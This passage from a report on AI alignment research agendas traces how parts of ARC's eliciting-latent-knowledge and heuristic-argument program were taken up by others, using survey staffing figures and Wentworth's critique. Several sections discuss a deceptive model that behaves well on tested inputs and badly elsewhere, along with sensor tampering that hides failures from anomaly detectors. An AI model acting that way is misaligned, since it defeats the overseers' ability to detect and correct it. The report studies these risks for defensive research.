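ARC kept the worst-case standard but gave up most of its 2021 approaches in favor of heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates what a network will do by following its calculations, without proving that the estimate is right. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that proof is often too demanding because it is hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, mathematicians haven't proved that every digit appears equally often in π. ARC therefore assumes that there is no pattern until someone finds one.

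An example in ARC's 2026 account of its research shows how heuristic estimation differs from sampling. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score for all numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, the scores add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. The heuristic estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers average zero, so it is 40/2³⁰, or almost zero.

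ARC wants to apply the same caution to AI systems, since a deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers tested and badly on others. A heuristic argument can still be wrong if it doesn't account for some pattern. ARC is betting that whenever this happens, someone can find a further argument that explains the pattern.

One intended use is anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond and the cameras. ARC hopes to explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, then flag any prediction made for a different reason, such as tampering. The other intended use is to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in tests, so that developers can train a model to make them even rarer.

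### Estimating without sampling

ARC's main recent result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights over random inputs. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and average the results.

A single neuron shows why a calculation can be more accurate than sampling. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with 0, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An average of 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues extend this kind of calculation through a whole network, one layer at a time. The activations stop following a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first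 cumulants describe the averages and the relationships between pairs of neurons, and the later ones measure departures from a bell curve.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer and ε is the target error. Wu and colleagues' method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the number of layers is fixed and the error is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. Their proof covers neurons that apply polynomial functions. In experiments with 256 standard neurons per layer, the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

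The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. In one test, sampling could process 5,695 inputs with the same amount of computation as Wu and colleagues' method, so it did worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. Their method had an error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

However, the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a tiny network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They expect that applying it to trained networks will require tracking how the weights change during training.

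In 2026 ARC opened the random-network problem to outsiders through a contest, promising at least $100,000 in prizes. It encouraged entrants to use AI models, partly to see how much they could contribute. ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and the contest focused on that weakness. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks had 32 layers in the first phase and 16 much wider layers in the second, which closed on 17 October.

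*A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions from the contest's first phase and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own. Almost none of these came with a public explanation, so the contest may have produced more good scores than ideas others can use. ARC gained outside help with its worst-case program by offering a problem that required entrants to do well only on average over random networks.

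### Whether ARC ever left the problem

ARC never left the problem, so the agenda as a whole never lost its founding organization. The Berkeley and EleutherAI papers also came out in 2022 and 2023, before ARC announced its change of approach. The history is therefore good evidence of which pieces other researchers wanted, but little evidence of how people respond when a founding organization leaves.

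ARC remains committed to eliciting latent knowledge but has put less effort into it than that commitment suggests. In its account of its research, ARC describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC's recent results are about estimating what networks do, and it hopes this work will eventually help reveal what they know. An outsider who worked directly on anomaly detection to the worst-case standard would be taking up a part of the agenda that very few people work on, even at ARC.

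### Whether dropping the worst case was right

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and became very skeptical of it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that ARC needed a way to explain any deception in a network without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details. He also thought some facts, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", had no deeper explanation. A method that accepted such facts without explanation might also accept that a model always behaves nicely, and miss the deception behind it.

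In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan was now more ambitious and easier to prove wrong. ARC would try to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the network's data as given and preferring simple ones. "Barack Obama" is a simple fact, while a model's good behavior is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC hasn't yet shown that it can find such explanations for trained networks. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

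Christiano's estimates give some support to researchers who dropped the worst-case standard. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives only a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the remaining cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent a disaster. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Better tools for finding what current models hide would help in the cases where existing methods could work.

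ARC also acknowledges that its approach may miss solutions that depend on how real networks happen to work. EleutherAI's probes may be an example, since they recovered most of the hidden answers even though the breaker can describe a model on which they would fail.

Christiano sees ARC as a backup for the remaining 20 to 30 percent. He thinks every computation probably has a good explanation, but that finding one is less likely than not to be practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Even so, a small group needs few resources compared with the size of the danger, and methods that rely on people recognizing bad behavior could all fail together. Most researchers were probably right to drop the worst-case standard, because it gave them little to test, but it would have been a mistake for everyone to do so, since the DeepMind experiments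 show that a failure ARC imagined can appear in real models.

### Where the working time went

Shallow Review, the online version of Arb Research's 2025 survey, estimates that 20 to 40 full-time equivalents worked on extracting latent knowledge, and it lists nine papers from that work. For heuristic explanations, its name for ARC's program, it estimates 1 to 10 and lists five papers. The survey describes both as aimed at the worst case. Worst-case fears do motivate the knowledge-extraction papers, but most of them measure success by performance on a set of test models. On these estimates, at least twice as many people worked on this average-case version as on ARC's program, and probably several times as many.

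| Piece | Adopter | Standard of success | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding truth without labels | Berkeley researchers | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Human judgments can teach models undetected errors |
| Testing what such methods find | Google DeepMind | Probes find knowledge despite distracting features | Better checks on future methods |
| Quirky models | EleutherAI | Share of the truthful–untruthful gap recovered | Recovering what systems know and people don't |
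| Models with secrets | Fellowship scholars with DeepMind researchers | Recovering a secret the researchers chose | Models may deceive their operators |
| Estimates for random networks | Contest entrants, alongside ARC | Lowest average error within a computing budget | ARC's is to build toward trained networks; most entrants published none |
| Heuristic arguments for any network | ARC, which kept this piece | No case in which the method fails | Alignment that still works for superhuman AI |

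## Which features of an agenda predict who takes it up

Outsiders took up the parts of eliciting latent knowledge that they could score on existing models, and left the worst-case theory to ARC. Similarly, academics working on corrigibility studied the shutdown button and mostly ignored successor agents. If adopters choose parts for their features, it should be possible to predict, when an organization drops an agenda, which parts will be taken up and by what kind of adopter.

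### The claim, one premise at a time

The argument starts from the limits adopters work under. A university group needs a question that reviewers recognize. A lab's safety team has to justify its use of computing power to a company that is training its next model. A MATS fellow has 10 to 12 weeks. An independent researcher can take years but seldom has much money for computing. This premise is fairly safe because people in each setting describe these limits themselves.

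Under those limits, four differences between parts of agendas seem most important: whether outsiders can recognize progress, how long a first result takes, how much computing the work needs, and whether current models are enough to study the problem. These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. Activation steering does well on all four. The tiling problem is more informative because it needs almost no computing and still attracts few people, so low computing needs aren't enough to attract researchers.

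The last premise is that adopters take only the parts of an agenda that fit their limits. An adopter may still not want a part that fits, since a university group, for example, has hundreds of other publishable questions to choose from. So even if every premise is true, the features predict who won't take up a part better than they predict who will.

The table below applies the claim to the cases in this report. "Several" means at least three cases support the entry.

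| Feature | Independent researcher | University group | Frontier lab | Fellowship program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can recognize progress | Not needed (several) | Required (several) | Helps a lot (several) | Helps a lot (several) |
| First result comes within months | Not needed (several) | Helps (one) | Helps a lot (several) | Required (several) |
| Computing costs little | Required (several) | Required (several) | Helps (one) | Helps (several) |
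| Current models are enough to study it | Not needed (several) | Not needed (several) | Helps a lot (several) | Helps a lot (several) |

The entry on universities and speed rests on weak-to-strong generalization, where theorists proved a theorem within about five months of OpenAI's paper. The entry on labs and computing rests on Superalignment, whose team couldn't get the computing power it had been promised. Even entries supported by several cases have exceptions. In 2023, three DeepMind researchers published theory about debate without testing it on any model. The table omits employers that take on a whole team because the only two, Goodfire and Resolution, wanted quite different things.

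A bigger weakness is that the claim came from the same cases that appear in the table as evidence for it. It is easy to find features that fit a dozen cases after reading them, so the claim needs to be tested on agendas that nobody chose with it in mind.

### What a survey of the whole field adds

The best available source is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers about 70 agendas over the year to 30 November 2025. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, so the figures predate Resolution and everything else this year. In the table below, an output can be a paper or a blog post. Coefficient Giving is the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

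| Agenda | FTEs | Outputs | Named funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 | None |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 | Nearly everyone, including frontier labs |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 | 15 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, US National Science Foundation, academic grants |
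| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 | Manifund, ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mila/CIFAR |
| Developmental interpretability, including Timaeus | 10–50 | 14 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 | 4 | Labs, EleutherAI's funders |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 4 | UK AISI |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 | None |
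| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 4 | None |
| Behavior alignment theory, including shutdown | 1–10 | 10 | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving |

Staffing estimates broadly fit the claim. Nine agendas are listed under theory, and all except the general entry for agent foundations have estimates, none above 10 full-time equivalents. These eight total between 14 and 73, so even the highest total is below the lowest estimate for reverse engineering alone. The largest agenda, the labs' work on adjusting existing models' outputs, is also the one that fits current models best.

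An agenda's ultimate goal matters less than one might expect. Arb Research classifies agendas by how hard a version of alignment they are meant to handle, and puts reverse engineering, tiling and heuristic explanations in the most pessimistic class. Far more people work on reverse engineering than on either of the other two. A newcomer can reverse-engineer a small part of an existing network within a month, however remote the final goal is, but nobody has found an equally easy first step for tiling.

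The survey can't show that features caused the difference, because popularity also makes an agenda more legible. The 2025 outputs for sparse coding include SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, and those for reverse engineering include a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. People built both benchmarks after many researchers had joined, and the benchmarks then gave new students a score to improve. If tiling had attracted 50 researchers in 2015, it might have standard test problems by now.

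### How far to trust the figures

Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says its staff aren't specialists in most of the subjects, so its estimates of how many people work on each agenda are wide ranges. The estimate for guaranteed-safe AI, which tries to prove that an AI system's outputs meet a formal specification, is 10 to 100 people. Weak-to-strong generalization could have anywhere from a fifth to twenty times as many people as the tiling problem. Readers can use the ranges to compare tiling with reverse engineering, but not to compare most neighboring entries in the table.

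People can appear under several agendas, so adding entries together counts some of them more than once. The "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability entries have the same list of names and the same estimate of 30 to 60, which suggests that somebody copied one from the other.

The output counts are even less reliable as a measure of progress. The six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda include a LessWrong topic page, and the five for heuristic explanations include *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which criticizes the program. Counting outputs per person also makes small theoretical agendas look very productive. The learning-theoretic agenda has two outputs per person, while sparse coding has less than one.

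The survey's bias toward legible work is a serious problem here because it would produce the pattern the claim predicts. Missing half of all illegible work, for example, would make legible agendas look more popular even if they weren't. The survey's compilers tried to correct for this by asking researchers what the survey had missed, and they warn that an omission is not strong evidence against a paper or a person.

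The survey also probably undercounts extraction. Its main search covered papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 known safety researchers. A theorist who takes a question from an alignment agenda but drops the reason for asking it may use none of those terms. Weak-to-strong generalization seems to be an example. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites at least four theoretical papers on it from two 2025 conferences, while the survey lists four outputs of any kind, only one of them clearly theoretical judging by its title.

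The survey's worst gap for this report is that it doesn't record where an agenda began or what kind of adopter continued it. It also moves inactive agendas to a section called the Graveyard, so the ones nobody adopted drop out of the comparison. The survey can therefore show whether legible agendas are larger, but not whether universities take up theorems and labs take up benchmarks. The traced cases are still the only evidence on that question.

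### Agendas that don't fit

Singular learning theory looks like a clear counterexample. It comes from an abstract branch of statistics, few machine learning researchers knew the mathematics, and the survey lists published critiques by two researchers. Timaeus still formed around it and found major funding.

The usual answer is that the theory is abstract but produces concrete results. Researchers can estimate its learning coefficient for an existing network and track it during training. Several of the outputs in the survey do similar work on small transformers. On this view, abstractness is not one of the four features, and the agenda fits within the limits of both a fellowship and a university.

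This answer is reasonable, but it came after the fact, and if the features can be redefined for every awkward case, they predict nothing. A fixed rule would help. One option is to ask whether a competent newcomer could get a numerical result from an existing model, or prove a theorem in an established field, within six months, which is possible in singular learning theory but not in tiling.

The learning-theoretic agenda is harder to reconcile with that rule. Its 2025 outputs include work by Kosoy and Alexander Appel on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than the best strategy it could have followed. Regret bounds are a standard topic in theoretical computer science, with their own conferences and literature. The agenda also had four named funders. Based on the table of features, university groups should have taken up parts of it, as they did with the off-switch game,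 but the survey found only three people. The most likely explanation is that outsiders have to learn a lot of unfamiliar mathematics before they can publish a result, so the rule has to include that learning time.

Weak-to-strong generalization is puzzling for a similar reason. It has all four advantages, so it should have been one of the most popular agendas in the field, but 2 to 20 people is a modest number even allowing for an undercount. Such features evidently make an agenda easier to take up but aren't enough to attract people.

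### People as carriers

Perhaps agendas go where particular people go, and the features of the agendas hardly matter. Irving took debate to four employers, and Sharkey's group took parameter decomposition to Goodfire. Leike brought three of Superalignment's topics to Anthropic. Demski kept working on the tiling problem when he had no employer. In each case, the people working on an agenda would have predicted its path better than its features.

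The survey isn't well suited to testing this because it groups work by method, even when an agenda depends on one person. Arb Research says it reorganized its 2025 list to be "less charisma-based and more about solution type". The entry for tiling agents still names only Demski, although one of its four outputs is by James Payor.

The explanation doesn't easily cover adoption by strangers. Charikar and colleagues proved their theorem without belonging to OpenAI's team, and Thornley took up the shutdown problem at Oxford without having worked at MIRI. Personal contact may often have played a part even so, since one of the off-switch papers came out of a workshop that MIRI supported, and Nanda mentored the MATS fellows who tested sparse autoencoders. But such contact doesn't explain why the strangers chose the parts they did. MIRI's workshops could have spread the whole of corrigibility, but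 the part academics took up was the shutdown button.

The people involved explain relocation well, along with most of the cases in which somebody kept the original reason for the work. An agenda's features better explain extraction, where the adopter never shared that reason. EleutherAI doesn't fit this division neatly, because it kept most of ARC's reason for the work without having ARC's people.

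### Funders as selectors

Researchers need an income to spend years on an agenda, so funders might be the ones choosing which agendas get taken up. UK AISI's funding drew hundreds of institutions to subjects the institute considered underrated, and MATS changed what its fellows studied by choosing different mentors.

Comparing Timaeus with Demski seems to support this view. The survey lists Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds as the supporters of developmental interpretability. Demski approached two of the same funders after leaving MIRI and at first received only $10,000. Developmental interpretability gained an organization, while Demski's agenda still depends largely on one researcher.

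But the funders may well have chosen differently because of features of the agendas. Timaeus could show early results and hire people to produce more of them. If funders prefer legible work, an agenda's features affect who takes it up by attracting funding, so the explanation based on funding and the one based on features are the same.

Funding also leads to less adoption than the explanation suggests. Scientist AI is a plan by Yoshua Bengio and others to build AI that helps with science without pursuing goals of its own. In 2025 it had six named funders, including the Gates Foundation, and an estimated 1 to 10 people working on it. The learning-theoretic agenda had more funders than staff.

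Arb Research doesn't compile funding totals, so the survey can show which funders support an agenda but not how much they give. A blank in the funding column doesn't mean that an agenda had no money, since Demski was living on donations that year. Coefficient Giving paid for the survey and is one of the funders listed most often in it. There is no sign that this affected the estimates, but it is another reason not to read much into the funding column.

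### Whether neglected agendas deserved it

Researchers may have avoided some agendas because they were bad. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when ARC also evaluated models, criticizes heuristic arguments on these grounds. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", so progress in aligning these systems probably will too. If so, outsiders showed good judgment in taking up probes rather than proofs.

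The record since then gives the argument some support. ARC's methods still don't work well on trained networks, and AI developers haven't yet learned anything useful from tiling theorems. MIRI's leaders, who knew their program better than anyone, lost hope in it.

Popularity isn't much of a guide to quality, though. Sparse coding had more outputs than any other interpretability agenda in the survey, but in the same twelve months DeepMind's team gave it a lower priority after finding that a simple classifier did better. Dozens of people may have been following one another. Researchers can also turn away from an agenda because its founder gives up. A researcher once paid by MIRI argued that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. But MIRI mainly cited a shortage of time, which is a much narrower reason for stopping.

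An agenda's quality also depends on its purpose. A method that will take thirty years to work is useless to someone who expects superintelligence in five, but excellent for someone who expects governments to agree on a long pause. Researchers who agree on all the theorems can therefore still disagree about whether to work on the agenda.

### Searching under the streetlight

John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions is one of the small theoretical agendas, thinks the field has drifted toward easy problems. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

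Wentworth's argument is mostly about selection. In his example, Alice and Bob enter the field through a program like MATS, and neither acts foolishly. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces something small but tangible, and continues with his funders' approval.

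Over a few years, this changes a whole field. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second stay. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94 percent of those remaining work on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but argues that the process would produce the same result if they weren't.

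Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, is also studying eliciting latent knowledge when she realizes that tampered sensors could make the failure undetectable. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then justifies the choice, for example by telling herself that a simpler version will still make useful progress. Wentworth blames recruitment from student clubs. He thinks that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD, and that people with that ability should form a community mostly separate from the current one.

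Wentworth's account of the labs adds a feature that the table leaves out, which is whether an agenda is compatible with racing to build powerful AI. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win that race and has to choose between two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's views can, with some effort, be reconciled with it. The executive makes the second thinker's theory official policy. If this is right, a lab can adopt almost any method but not a theory that implies it should stop. None of the traced cases tests this directly, but it would help explain why the labs showed little interest in MIRI's program.

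Wentworth's critics have good replies. One reviewer thought much of what he condemns is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. The same reviewer repeated interpretability researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor but a few people do good work anyway, so alignment may be no worse than normal. Another reviewer found his account of flinching insightful but disliked the assumption that alignment exists to solve one given problem, and thought people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

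The account of flinching is also nearly impossible to test, because Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalization. ARC's contest on random networks was also a simplification, which ARC presents as a step toward the hard problem, and outsiders can't tell a sensible first step from a flinch. It is also unclear which problems are easy. Wentworth uses debate as his example, but Irving and colleagues spent years on the obfuscated arguments problem and couldn't avoid it, and Arb Research puts debate in its most pessimistic class.

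The selection argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on claims about what anyone is thinking. It can also be tested against the feature account. If adopters choose parts that fit their limits, as the feature account holds, few people should start on illegible problems, whereas if Wentworth is right, a fair number start and then leave.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to check Wentworth's account would be to follow newcomers. AFFINE's organizers, for instance, could record what each of their seminar's thirty participants is working on in 2028. If most have moved to easier subjects, the selection argument will be much stronger. The organizers could also compare participants who found funding with those who didn't. If the funded ones stay with the hard problems and the others leave, money matters more than difficulty.

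UK AISI's applicants offer a better test of the funders' influence. About 40 groups reached the institute's shortlist but received no funding. If those groups do the proposed research anyway, the funder mostly paid for work that would have happened without it. If they drop it while similar funded groups continue, the funder's choices determined who took up the work. The institute presumably chose the better proposals, which would bias the comparison, but groups just above and just below the cutoff should be fairly similar.

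To test whether personal ties or an agenda's features predict who takes it up, someone could find papers that use part of an agenda its founding organization has left and check which authors had worked with its founders. If personal ties matter, most authors should have worked with them. If features matter, the authors who hadn't should cluster on the parts that are quick to learn and easy to score. The institute's next hires are also a small test, because Irving's group has left and any new theorists who chose to work on debate there would be choosing it without him.

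The quality of an agenda's ideas is the hardest feature to isolate. AI models are getting better at writing proofs, which may help, because a first theoretical result becomes quicker to reach while the agenda itself stays the same. If slow results kept people away, theoretical agendas should gain adopters over the next year or two, starting with fellows and students. If few people take them up even when a theorem takes days, either the ideas weren't good enough or the real obstacle is learning them well enough to know which theorem to ask a model to prove.
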